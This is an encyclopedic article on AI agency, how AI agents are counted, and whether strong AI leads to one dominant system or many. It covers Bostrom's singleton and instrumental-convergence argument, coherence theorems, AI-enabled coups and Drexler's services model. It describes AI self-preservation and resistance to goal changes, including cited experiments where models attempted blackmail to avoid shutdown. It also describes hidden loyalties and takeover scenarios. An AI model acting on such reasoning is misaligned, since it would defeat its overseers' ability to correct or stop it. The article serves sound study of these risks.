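# Agency and autonomy of strong AI in futures with one dominant system or many

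## What it means to call an AI an agent, and to count agents

An AI agent is a computer system that works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or placing orders, with only partial human supervision. Strong AI is an AI system that performs at or above human level across most cognitive work. Whether a strong AI would be an agent with goals of its own is a question in the philosophy of mind, but the answer also affects forecasts about power. Some writers expect one AI system to end up in control of the world. Others expect a large population of AI systems, companies and states that trade with one another and hold one another in check. People who picture strong AI as a single determined actor tend to expect the first outcome, and people who picture it as a range of services or a workforce tend to expect the second, but neither conclusion necessarily follows.

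In 1980, the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the thesis that a computer running the right program would really understand and think. The phrase now commonly refers to a system's capabilities. The philosopher List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies it to systems that come close to human flexibility and generality, a standard that the chatbots of the mid-2020s already go some way towards meeting. The definition above is more demanding and closer to what he calls artificial general intelligence.

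### Agency, autonomy, goals and adaptability

Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by choosing actions based on their expected effects. A goal is a state of affairs that the system acts to bring about. Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without step-by-step human direction. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a stable goal explains a system's behaviour, so that the behaviour changes when the means of reaching the goal change. Adaptability is the capacity to change methods, or even goals, in response to new conditions.

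A system can have much of one of these properties and little of another. Suppose a company gives a coding assistant a week to move its billing software to a new database. Nobody checks on it before Friday, so its autonomy is high. It plans the move, runs tests, and writes a replacement when an old component doesn't work with the new database, which takes agency and adaptability of method. It has no adaptability about ends, because the company chose the end and the assistant keeps to it. If the company switches on a mode in which an engineer must approve every command, the assistant's autonomy drops to almost nothing, but its skill doesn't change. A script that copies the company's files every night may run unattended for years, but it cannot choose between actions, and it fails if somebody renames a folder. An assistant that leaves its task to tidy unrelated files has kept its autonomy but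 lost its goal-directedness, unless tidying was its goal all along. It is hard to tell from the outside which of these has happened, and researchers have begun to measure the difference (see "Experiments on whether models pursue stable goals").

AI companies define agents differently. OpenAI defines them as systems that independently accomplish tasks on a user's behalf, while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own steps and use of tools. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) cite both definitions but instead use "agenticness", which is a matter of degree and has five dimensions.

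| Dimension | What it covers | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | Perceiving, understanding and changing the surroundings | Share of tool calls that are fully correct |
| Learning and adaptation | Improving performance and adjusting behaviour to new conditions | Share of steps that merely repeat earlier ones |
| Autonomy | Operating without outside guidance | How much involvement the system requests from its user |
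| Goal-directed behaviour | Forming, understanding and achieving objectives | Whether a goal survives distraction and attempts at redirection |
| Temporal coherence | Keeping memory, context and intent consistent over time | Distance between the system's present internal state and a reference state |

Some of these measures are simple arithmetic. The rate of repetition, for instance, is one minus the ratio of distinct actions or states to steps. An agent that takes forty steps but reaches only ten distinct states scores 0.75, a sign that it keeps returning to the same states. For autonomy, Lassiter and Bent report a scale by Feng and colleagues based on the user's role. It runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, who can read the logs but cannot intervene. Feng and colleagues hold that developers can set autonomy independently of capability, as with the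 approval mode.

Goal-directedness is harder to reduce. On a scale that Lassiter and Bent take from Chiappetta and Mahari, a system at level 1 can restate its goal but loses it under slight pressure, and a system at level 4 holds to it robustly across contexts. A customer with a week-long task wants something near level 4, as does anyone who wants a system that an attacker can't persuade to abandon its goal. But the same firmness would make a wrong goal hard to correct. The measures of temporal coherence look the least mature. McCants's "hysteresis index" compares a system's internal responses to the same probe at two different times. The index rises as the responses drift apart, but McCants describes a *low* value as the sign of instability.

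### What the attribution claims

All these scales describe what a system does. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) reminds software engineers that agency means something different in philosophy, where it concerns intentions and whether an agent's mental states cause its acts. Calling the billing assistant an agent can therefore be a modest claim about what it does or a very large one about its intentions and mental states.

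The most modest version is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we treat a system as if it had beliefs and desires and see whether its behaviour becomes easier to predict. Someone playing a chess program does well to assume that it wants to win and knows how the pieces move, because working out the electrical state of the chips would be hopeless. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour people can "usefully and voluminously" predict this way is an intentional system by definition, so there is no further fact to look for. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws a weaker conclusion, treating the stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about what a system really is and calling for independent evidence before anyone ascribes intentions to a language model.

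List argues that a good explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is a sign of real agency but does not make a system an agent by definition, just as a driving licence is a sign that its holder can drive but is not the ability itself. He takes agency to consist in a certain internal organisation. The system has states that represent how things are, states that represent or rank how things should be, and a causal link between those states and what it does. The link means that without the state, the system would not have performed the action, and that with it, the system would also have performed the action in other, similar circumstances. To test for this in the billing assistant, a researcher could look for an internal state that represents "billing runs on the new database", alter it, and check whether the assistant's work changes.

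An obvious objection is that language models give inconsistent answers to differently worded questions, and may only be matching statistical patterns. List replies with Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that, although training rewards a model only for good predictions, an accurate picture of the world helps with predictions, so states that work like beliefs may arise as a by-product. Whether they do is largely an empirical matter. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) found some support when they tested models on data about places and historical figures. The models had learned representations of space and time that held up when the prompts varied, and individual artificial neurons encoded coordinates. These findings are decent evidence for something like beliefs, but little evidence of desires, since a system can represent the world without having goals. The forecasts about power depend mostly on desires.

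Other philosophers set stricter conditions for agency. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) mentions Harry Frankfurt, who stressed reflection on one's own motives, and Fischer and Ravizza, for whom a responsible agent must recognise and respond to reasons. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that AI systems have no agency in any meaningful sense. On its account, agency requires an intention of one's own, a conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility, whereas AI systems get their purposes from outside and behave deterministically, apart from randomness that developers deliberately build in. It adds that talk of independent agents draws attention away from the organisations that build and deploy these systems.

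The appeal to determinism is the weaker part of this. Humans also consist of mindless parts, and List replies that choice belongs to the level at which we describe the whole agent, whatever happens in its cells or circuits. The point about borrowed purposes is stronger. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) grant that people still set most of the end goals of current AI agents and leave the machine only the sub-goals and plans, but they deny that agency has to work this way. Animals and humans revise their ends as well as their plans, and the more of an agent's behaviour is hard-wired, the worse it copes with change. If that is right, developers who want flexible systems have a reason to let them revise their ends too.

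*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that existing systems already pursue goals that differ from those of their makers and users, because the goals emerge from training, prompts and accumulated memories that no person fully controls. Some of the evidence is too weak to establish this, since a system may also fail to do what a user wanted because it misunderstood the request. The experiments the paper cites in which models attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down are harder to explain as misunderstandings.

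Chai and Railton's own proposal is to stop looking for a threshold. They describe an agent by a profile of seven capacities:

- representing the environment, its own state and the options open to it
- having goals and directing resources towards them
- assigning expected values to possible actions
- selecting an action on that basis
- planning over time and monitoring progress
- learning from the mismatch between expectation and outcome
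- doing all of this more or less without outside control

A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle has a low agency profile, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. Both differ in kind from a grain of sand that a current carries along the same path. The profile provides the explanation and the word "agent" alone adds little to it, so it matters little that a concept that includes vacuum cleaners may seem too broad.

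Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents are conscious, and they leave open whether human-like generality would require consciousness. Consciousness bears heavily on whether an AI can deserve blame or have interests that count morally, but it matters less for the distribution of power. Whether an AI could take over a power grid, for example, depends on its representations, goals and plans, and an unconscious system might have all of those.

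### Which thing is the agent

Even if everybody agrees that the billing assistant is an agent, it is still unclear what "the billing assistant" refers to. It could be the model, the trained network with fixed numerical weights that thousands of other customers are using at the same moment. It could be one instance, a single running copy of the model. It could be the instance together with its tools, its access rights and the file in which it keeps notes from one day to the next. If the assistant has handed parts of the job to ten helpers, it could be the whole team. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) mentions six framings of an AI self in the literature, which also include the lineage of successive versions and the recognisable character.

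The philosopher David Chalmers considers several candidates for the individual behind a conversation, and *Where is the Mind?* (2026) retraces his reasoning. He rules out the model because it is an abstract mathematical function, which need not be running anywhere. He also rules out the hardware, because one conversation can move between machines, and several individuals would then take turns in a single exchange. A third candidate is the "virtual instance", the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever the hardware. This becomes a problem if the provider switches to a different model partway through. Chalmers therefore identifies the individual with the thread, a series of virtual instances that take over the conversation from one another. *Where is the Mind?* keeps the virtual instance and accepts that a switch of model brings in another mind.

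That debate concerns minds. For agency, it may help to ask which part of the system holds the goal. If the company replaces the model but keeps the notes file, and the work continues towards the same end, then the goal was in the notes, and the agent is the larger system of which the model was a replaceable part. If the new model reads the same notes and pursues a different end, the weights mattered more. The test fits List's view that agency belongs to the whole system and not to the device it runs on. The answer may well differ between goals. The assignment could be in the notes, for example, while a general habit of pleasing the user is in the weights.

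Arbel and colleagues use an invented case to show how quickly agents can become hard to count. A householder taps "yes" when an app offers to speed up the internet connection. The app's agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out many cheap open-source agents to probe the router and the neighbourhood. Three months later federal investigators arrive, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The app's agent and its copies may count as one culprit or eighteen, and some of the open-source agents no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects an AI's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which picks out a lasting unit with coherent goals that a penalty could affect. Neither a model nor an instance is reliably such a unit, because a cluster of copies may share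 goals, compete, or do some of each.

The same difficulty affects any forecast about one AI or many. If a million instances of a model take their goals from the weights they share, they will work toward the same ends, and for practical purposes the world contains one very large actor. If the same million instances instead take their goals from a million employers, they will often work against each other.

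### Groups as agents

A team can also be an agent in its own right. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Philip Pettit define an agent as a system with representational states, motivational states, and the capacity to process both so that it acts when its surroundings don't match its goals. Their standard example is a simple robot, as *Beyond Personhood* (2024) notes, but the definition does not require a single body or brain. A group agent is a collective, such as a company, whose behaviour is best explained by beliefs and goals of the group as a whole.

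A voting puzzle that List and Pettit made well known shows why a group can count as an agent in addition to its members. Three directors must decide about a product, and company policy is to release it only if it is both safe and profitable. Anna thinks it is both, Ben thinks it is safe but unprofitable, and Carla thinks it is profitable but unsafe. So a majority thinks the product is safe and a majority thinks it is profitable, but a majority opposes release. A company that adopted the majority view on every question would contradict its own policy. To stay consistent, it must take at least one position that most of its directors reject, so its view can't be just a tally of theirs. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) summarises an older argument by the philosopher Peter French, who locates the corporate agent in the organisation chart and decision rules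 that turn what individuals intend and do into a decision of the corporation.

Chai and Railton add that a corporation can outlive its members, own what none of them owns and answer in court as a unit, all without a unified psyche. AI systems could also form such groups. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) discusses the possibility of fully automated corporations with beliefs and goals distinct from those of the AI agents inside them. These corporations might be designed, or they might emerge from markets for AI services. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) raises the concern that several simpler systems could form a "super-agent" that nobody intended. According to *From AGI to ASI*, researchers do not yet know how much a group gains when its members are copies of one model.

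### One decision-maker at the top

The largest group would be the whole world. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers would include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

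The definition of a singleton specifies what the top level can do but not what it is made of. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and a universal moral code that enforces itself because its followers favour one another and outsiders benefit from joining. Such a code counts if it produces coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour at the level of world society, which makes it close to a group agent. A singleton could also contain an enormous variety of independent agents with different aims, as a liberal state does. If the singleton were a machine, it might stay almost invisible, enforcing a few background conditions and otherwise leaving people alone.

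All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. But Bostrom warns that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation, with no rival to overtake it, take in its emigrants or set a better example. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, partly because of the historical trend from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. That trend is weak support, because although political units have grown, the number of sovereign states also rose steeply during the twentieth century. His separate argument from a decisive technological lead is covered in "Bostrom's argument for a single superintelligent agent".

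In a unipolar outcome, one dominant AI system or AI-equipped actor shapes the future. In a multipolar outcome, several do, and none can override the rest. A unipolar outcome is not quite the same as Bostrom's "singleton", since a democratic world republic would be a singleton without any dominant AI.

### Two separate questions

An AI has a goal of its own, as the term is used here, if it would keep pursuing that goal after its users and operators stopped asking it to. Whether AI systems have such goals is a separate question from how many decision-makers the world has at the highest level, and every combination of answers is possible.

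| | One decision-maker at the top | Many decision-makers at the top |
|---|---|---|
| **AI with goals of its own** | A superintelligent machine pursues an end that nobody gave it and stops every rival. | Several AI systems with different ends trade and bargain with one another and with human states, and none can override the rest. |
| **AI without goals of its own** | An elected world government uses AI to collect taxes and inspect weapons sites, and the AI does only what officials order. | Rival states and companies each run AI tools for their own purposes. |

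An argument that AI will have goals of its own therefore does not establish that one AI will rule. Chai and Railton even think that other AI agents would have reason to help prevent one AI from becoming dominant, because it would threaten their plans as much as those of humans. That is plausible if the other agents notice the danger in time, can act together, and do not expect to do better by siding with the likely winner.

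Power could become concentrated even if AI systems remain tools, as the example of the elected world government shows. Group agency also complicates the rows of the table. A collection of AI tools, none with a goal of its own, might be organised so that the whole pursues a goal, and an inspector who examined the tools one at a time would not find it.

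## Bostrom's argument for a single superintelligent agent

Nick Bostrom developed the best-known argument for a unipolar outcome over about a decade. In his 2005 essay on singletons, Bostrom described how a technological lead could leave the world with a single decision-maker at the top. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he asked what a superintelligence, an AI that reasons far better than any human, would have reason to do. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* combined the two lines of thought and added an account of how quickly such a lead could open up. The argument has five steps:

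1. A superintelligent AI has a final goal, which it pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else.
2. That goal could be almost anything, because great intelligence does not guarantee humane aims.
3. Power helps with almost any goal, so the AI has a reason to seek resources, better technology and its own survival.
4. The AI improves itself so fast that it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevent all rivals from catching up.
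5. The AI uses this advantage to stop its rivals, and the world has a singleton.

The first three steps are about an AI with its own goals, even if programmers originally chose them. The fourth step does not depend on such goals, since a company could gain the same lead by directing an obedient system to improve itself. The fifth requires someone who wants to hold rivals back, but that could be the company. The 2005 essay leaves open whether it is the company or the AI, referring only to an "agency" with a decisive lead. One of the dangers it lists is that a state, an elite group or an individual uses superintelligence to harm everyone else.

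### Almost any goal, and the same few means

Bostrom calls the second step the orthogonality thesis. He argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A brilliant planner could therefore have no final goal except calculating the digits of pi, or counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

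An old objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise what is good and would then want it. Bostrom first replies with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. But the thesis can still hold if Hume was wrong. An AI might have desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might be excellent at planning but unable to recognise moral facts. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

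These arguments concern which goals an AI could have. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on the book, the philosopher John Danaher observes that Bostrom's replies to critics rely on final goals that are stable and overwhelming. He also notes that Bostrom claims only that programmers *could* give an AI such goals. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis, on which superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. His examples include physically possible machines as well as AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no real computer could run. Neither version is about which goals developers are likely to produce. Bostrom did add that a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build in than human-like values, but he wrote this before developers trained their most capable systems on enormous amounts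 of human writing. Today it would probably be hard to build a capable language model whose only goal was to count sand.

The third step is the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Bostrom discusses five, and all of them apply to an AI that wants to calculate pi:

- **Self-preservation.** It will calculate no more digits after somebody switches it off.
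- **Goal-content integrity.** It will calculate fewer digits if an engineer gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change.
- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning leads to better plans for calculating pi.
- **Technological perfection.** Faster algorithms and more efficient machines produce more digits from the same materials.
- **Resource acquisition.** More energy and matter allow it to build more computers.

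Giving an AI a modest goal may not do much to limit the resources it uses. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check that there really are 32, then to check its checks, and so on. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the AI continues as long as it has no better use for the resources. The example works only for an agent that keeps trying to raise its probability of success, however small the gain. An AI that was satisfied with 99.9 percent certainty would stop checking and take no more resources. With an open-ended goal like calculating pi, however, even an agent that accepted less than full certainty would always have a use for another computer.

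Bostrom also suggests that, for some purposes, it makes more sense to count AI agents by their final goals than by their bodies, memories or personalities. Software can copy itself, swap memories and download skills, so an AI may not care much whether a particular copy survives. On this view, a thousand instances working towards the same final goal would be a single agent, and changing one instance's goal would end something important about it even if the program kept running. This makes a singleton easier to imagine, but only if the copies keep the same goal once they have different tasks and memories.

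In the 2012 paper, Bostrom warns against relying on an AI's good behaviour. An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as that brings it more digits. If it expected more digits from a world without humans, its behaviour would change at once. Bostrom concludes that we should not rely on incentives alone to keep a future superintelligence safe. Developers would have to get the goal right before the AI became powerful enough to do without them, and he stresses that this may be hard even for people who know how to build the intelligence.

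### How a lead becomes decisive

A desire for power does not make anyone powerful. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the speed of improvement with a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled design effort that goes into making an AI system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of making further gains. While humans do all the design work, optimisation power grows slowly. Once the AI does most of it, each gain in its intelligence also increases optimisation power. If recalcitrance then stays constant, the system's intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel out and growth is linear.

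Exponential growth alone doesn't produce a singleton. A rival that is three months behind on the same curve will still be three months behind a year later. The leader would also have to do something irreversible in those three months, such as disabling the rival's computers. Whether it could depends on the length of the delay and on how quickly it can turn new abilities into control over the physical world (see "A model of whether one or several superintelligences survive" for the effect of the delay). The 2005 essay says only that the leader could use its better technology to keep others from catching up, especially in areas that matter for its security.

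### Money pumps and maximisers

The argument starts from an AI with a final goal, and many writers on AI safety have thought that competence alone would supply one. They expected any sufficiently capable AI to act as if it were maximising a single utility function. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

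EU(action) = Σ P(outcome given the action) × U(outcome)

Suppose a delivery AI assigns a utility of 10 to an on-time delivery, 7 to a slightly late one and 0 to a missed one. If it takes the motorway, it has an 80 percent chance of arriving on time and a 20 percent chance of missing the delivery, so the expected utility is 8. If it takes the back road, it always arrives slightly late, so the expected utility is 7, and an AI that maximises expected utility will therefore take the motorway.

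In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asks why an AI would behave like this, since it has no reason to care that a formula is popular among academics. The usual answer is that an agent that departs from the formula will lose out by its own standards. The standard illustration is the money pump, in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 unit to swap what it has for something it prefers.

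| Trade | What the agent has afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | 0 |
| It swaps A for C, because it prefers C to A | C | 1 |
| It swaps C for B, because it prefers B to C | B | 2 |
| It swaps B for A, because it prefers A to B | A | 3 |

The agent is back where it started, but 3 units poorer. If it began with 100 units and never learned, it would have 1 left after 33 rounds. A superintelligence would presumably not let this happen.

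The money pump tells against circular preferences, but a single utility function requires more than the absence of circles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences between gambles meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** For any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
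- **Transitivity.** If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- **Independence.** If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble on A to an otherwise identical gamble on B.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is better than B and another is worse.

The theorem does not involve money pumps or exploitation, and it does not show that clever agents meet its conditions. Anyone who uses it to predict an AI's behaviour has to argue separately that the AI meets them.

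### Do competent agents have to maximise?

Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem closes this gap, focusing on the assumption of completeness. An AI that buys for a museum might have no preference between a medieval manuscript and a Roman vase. If it were exactly indifferent, a small bonus added to either one, such as a free display case, would make it prefer that one. But it may still have no preference, because it has no common scale on which to compare the two. Its preferences are then incomplete, and it has no single utility function.

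A trader could try to exploit the gap by offering the vase for the manuscript, which the AI may accept. The trader then offers the same manuscript with a page torn out in exchange for the vase, and the AI may accept again, since the torn page doesn't settle the comparison either. It has now exchanged a good manuscript for a damaged one. The AI can avoid this by never taking anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It would then refuse the damaged manuscript and keep the vase. Following this rule never requires the AI to act against its preferences, provided that it knows what offers are coming and can plan ahead. So an agent can be very capable and hard to exploit without maximising anything.

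One reader replied to Thornley that his definition of a coherence theorem is too strict. On a looser definition, which the reader attributes to Yudkowsky, a coherence theorem shows that an agent that avoids a particular kind of self-defeating behaviour is consistent in some corresponding way. This is a reasonable defence of the term "coherence theorem", but it does not support the prediction that all highly capable AI systems will maximise one utility function.

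In practice, it may also not be worth avoiding every possible money pump. A board of directors can have circular preferences even when every director is consistent. Suppose three directors must choose between Leeds, Lyon and Turin as the site of a factory. One ranks them in that order, the next prefers Lyon, then Turin, then Leeds, and the last prefers Turin, then Leeds, then Lyon. Majorities then prefer Leeds to Lyon, Lyon to Turin, and Turin to Leeds. Companies with boards that vote like this survive fierce competition, presumably because nobody tries to exploit the cycle by selling them the same three sites over and over. People who exploit companies usually rely on better information or greater market power, and even perfectly consistent preferences do not protect against either.

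Bostrom makes a similar point about beliefs. A clever bookmaker could arrange bets that guarantee a loss for any agent whose probabilities break the rules of probability theory. But an agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by leaving its probabilities inconsistent and avoids a lot of calculation. He therefore sees no strong general reason for an AI to remove every inconsistency. His own argument requires only that an AI cares about the future in some way and is good at finding means to its ends, not that it is a perfect maximiser.

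### Maximising without wanting anything

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah accepts that an advanced AI may maximise some utility function but argues that we learn little from this, because any behaviour maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to everything else. A robot that twitches forever is then a perfect maximiser, although it has no use for resources and no reason to resist being switched off. The same reasoning applies to the agent in the money pump, which may value having C at noon, B at one o'clock and A at two. Charging it for those trades is then no more exploitative than selling a passenger a round trip, which also leaves her where she began with less money.

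Shah is right about the logic, and his critics mostly accept it, but they disagree about how much it matters. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez suggests that behaviour is goal-directed when a utility function describes it more briefly than any plainer account. "It twitches" is shorter than a utility function that rewards each twitch, so the utility function adds nothing. For a chess program, "it tries to win" is much shorter than a list of every move it would make in every position. This definition fits well with Dennett's intentional stance and makes goal-directedness a matter of degree. It also means we have to look at a particular AI's behaviour to find out how goal-directed it is.

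In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agent values only the final state, not anything along the way. Under that restriction, consistency is no longer trivial. For example, an agent that cares only about where it is and how much money it has at midnight can't justify paying to travel in a circle. They make clear that the result depends on this restriction, because if the agent may also value the earlier steps for their own sake, any behaviour is optimal for some set of values.

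Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that an AI can face pressure to become more consistent, though this doesn't prove that it will. If the AI already cares somewhat about outcomes and notices that its inconsistencies keep making it lose things it values, it has a reason to reduce them, and over time it may come to look more like a maximiser. I think this pressure is real but weaker than it may appear, at least when an AI is designing its own successor. Suppose the AI has the circular preferences in the table above and removes the circle by building a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to swap C for A, which the original AI would consider paying for a worse outcome because it prefers C to A.

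The replies all assume that the AI cares about outcomes, and no theorem can show that it does. The way developers train AI systems is a better reason to expect it. If they reward a system for results, such as software that passes its tests, a system that keeps returning to where it started will score badly, and training will tend to remove the habit. Customers also pay for results. These are good reasons to expect some goal-directedness, but they leave open how far ahead the goals reach and whether the AI would keep pursuing them after its users stopped asking. The time horizon matters because an AI that wants the tests to pass by five o'clock would have much less reason to take over the world than one that wants to calculate pi forever.

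### Obedient AI in the hands of a few people

Even if every AI did exactly what its operators asked, a small group of people could use AI to seize power, as the ambitious machine does in Bostrom's argument. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how this might happen. Seizing a country by force has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials who can refuse, but advanced AI could do their work without refusing.

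They describe three ways in which this could help a small group:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that are loyal only to him.
- The leaders of an AI company could train a hidden loyalty to themselves into systems that other people then buy and rely on, including military robots that pass every security test.
- A few officials or executives could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, weapons development and hacking.

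The hidden loyalty makes it hard to say whether an AI has goals of its own. To the general who bought them, the robots would look like independent agents, because they would pursue an aim he never gave them and cannot change. But the aim comes from an executive, who may be able to change it whenever she likes, so to her the robots would be tools.

To rule the world, a group that seized one country would also need a decisive lead over other countries, which may have capable AI systems of their own. A coup would be most dangerous in the country with the most advanced AI, because the group might then have that lead as well as control of the state.

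A commenter on the post for *AI-enabled coups* argues that an attempted human coup could lead to an AI takeover. If an AI seized a country on someone's orders and then handed over power, that would be some evidence that developers had succeeded in making AI do what people want. But the plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the seizure, and they couldn't easily have other people watch it at the same time. If the AI had its own aims, the plotters would have given it an excellent opportunity to keep power for itself.

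The remedies differ from those that suit Bostrom's original argument. Making an AI more obedient reduces the danger that it will act on its own goals, but an AI that obeys only a few people can make a coup easier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies set and enforce rules against such misuse, check their systems for hidden loyalties and share access to their strongest models among several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. A rule that an AI must refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, would give it limited independence from its operators.

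### Whether a singleton would be good, and how likely it is

Bostrom does not consider a singleton inherently disastrous, and his case for one rests on problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. Arms races are expensive even if nobody goes to war, and with future weapons they could end in extinction. A race to colonise space could use up much of what the colonisers were racing for, as a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts. Evolution could also lead to a world dominated by the beings that copy themselves fastest. They might have no time for anything that people now value, and no single power among many could slow down without falling behind. A singleton could change which traits bring success. If people created one before a new technology was developed, it could also share the benefits more fairly than a group that had won a race to develop it.

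Apart from the danger that one failure at the top ruins a whole civilisation, Bostrom warns that some kinds of singleton would need extra layers of bureaucracy, and that trying to create one by force could cause heavy losses when other powers can fight back. A bad singleton might also last forever if surveillance and mind control let it stop every internal challenge. A good one could reduce some of these dangers by keeping a variety of societies within it. The benefits of world coordination all depend on a singleton with decent aims, but the winner in the five-step argument may care only about pi, so those benefits are not a reason to welcome whichever AI gets ahead.

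Bostrom thought a singleton more likely than not, partly because political units have grown larger over a long period. He also pointed to technologies that could help create one, including better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI, and to catastrophes that could build support for world government, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Cryptography, however, might make central control harder. He gave no date for his estimate, and it covers every kind of singleton, with or without a dominant AI, so it is not his probability that one AI will take over.

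Bostrom's emphasis changed between 2005 and 2012. In the earlier essay, the superintelligent singleton is a friendly and almost invisible machine. In *The Superintelligent Will*, it is an agent with no serious rivals that could have almost any final goal and would probably send self-copying probes in all directions to gather resources. Bostrom is also more careful in the later paper about outcomes with no clear winner. He grants that an AI that suspects it has powerful rivals faces strategic questions that nobody fully understands, and that these may substantially change what it has reason to do. Such an AI might alter its own final goals. For example, if others will trade only with partners they can trust, it could make keeping its promises a final goal and let them inspect its code to confirm the change.

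## Drexler's proposal of superintelligent services without a central agent

Bostrom's argument begins with an AI that has a final goal and ends with that AI in control of the world. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, rejects the starting point. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepts that AI could come to outperform people at every kind of work, and that this could happen quickly, but he denies that one agent must have all this ability. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), the ability is spread across many services, each of which does a particular kind of task on request.

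### General intelligence as a stock of services

In a 2018 talk with the same title as the report, Drexler described a service as doing something that somebody wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". One of his main examples is translation. A system that translates chemistry textbooks will do better if it understands chemistry, history and human motives, so a superhuman translation service might know more about the world than any person, but it would still only turn one text into another and then stop.

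Drexler defends his proposal with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which implies that a highly intelligent system can have a goal as small as translating a page by noon. Such a goal gives the system little reason to seek power. But a small goal isn't enough, as Bostrom's example of an AI that endlessly checks its 32 paperclips shows. The task itself must include limits on time and resources, so that checking a translation for the thousandth time counts as waste.

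The services are comprehensive because they include developing new services. If no existing service can do a task, the customer can ask the development services to build one that can. For Drexler, the ability to supply any skill on request amounts to general intelligence, even if no single system has all the skills. He also distinguishes learning, for which we call a child intelligent, from competence at hard problems, for which we call an expert intelligent. AI developers can separate the two. A maker of self-driving cars, for example, can collect experience from a million cars, train a better driving system centrally and send it to all of them, so that the cars drive well without any of them learning on its own.

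### Faster AI research without a self-improving AI

In Bostrom's fourth step, an AI improves itself until nobody can catch up. Drexler points out that AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as designing chips, testing training methods and writing benchmarks. If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate these too, one after another. By 2017 researchers had systems that searched for better neural network designs. Each improvement makes the next one easier to find, so progress can accelerate, as in Bostrom's ratio, without any program having to rewrite itself.

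Drexler also claims that a system able to redesign itself would first have to be good at designing AI. Its developers could use that skill in their ordinary research before any system was good at seizing power, and would then have highly capable services to help them deal with dangerous agents.

Drexler expects the world to include AI agents. He counts a self-driving car as one because it plans and acts, and he expects people to want many more. In his model, AI development produces agents but doesn't need to be an agent itself.

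### Designing and building a hospital

Suppose a regional health authority wants a new 300-bed hospital and uses AI services to plan it. The work might follow a scheme that Drexler gives for engineering design. One service interviews doctors, nurses and patients about their needs. Another turns their answers into specifications, such as the number of operating theatres and the longest acceptable distance from the emergency entrance to a scanner. A design service produces several hundred plans, simulates a bad flu winter in each, and keeps the best twenty. Services from other suppliers check these for fire hazards and hidden costs. The authority's board then chooses from five plans with different trade-offs. Building firms use further services, each with its own budget and end date, to order steel and schedule crews.

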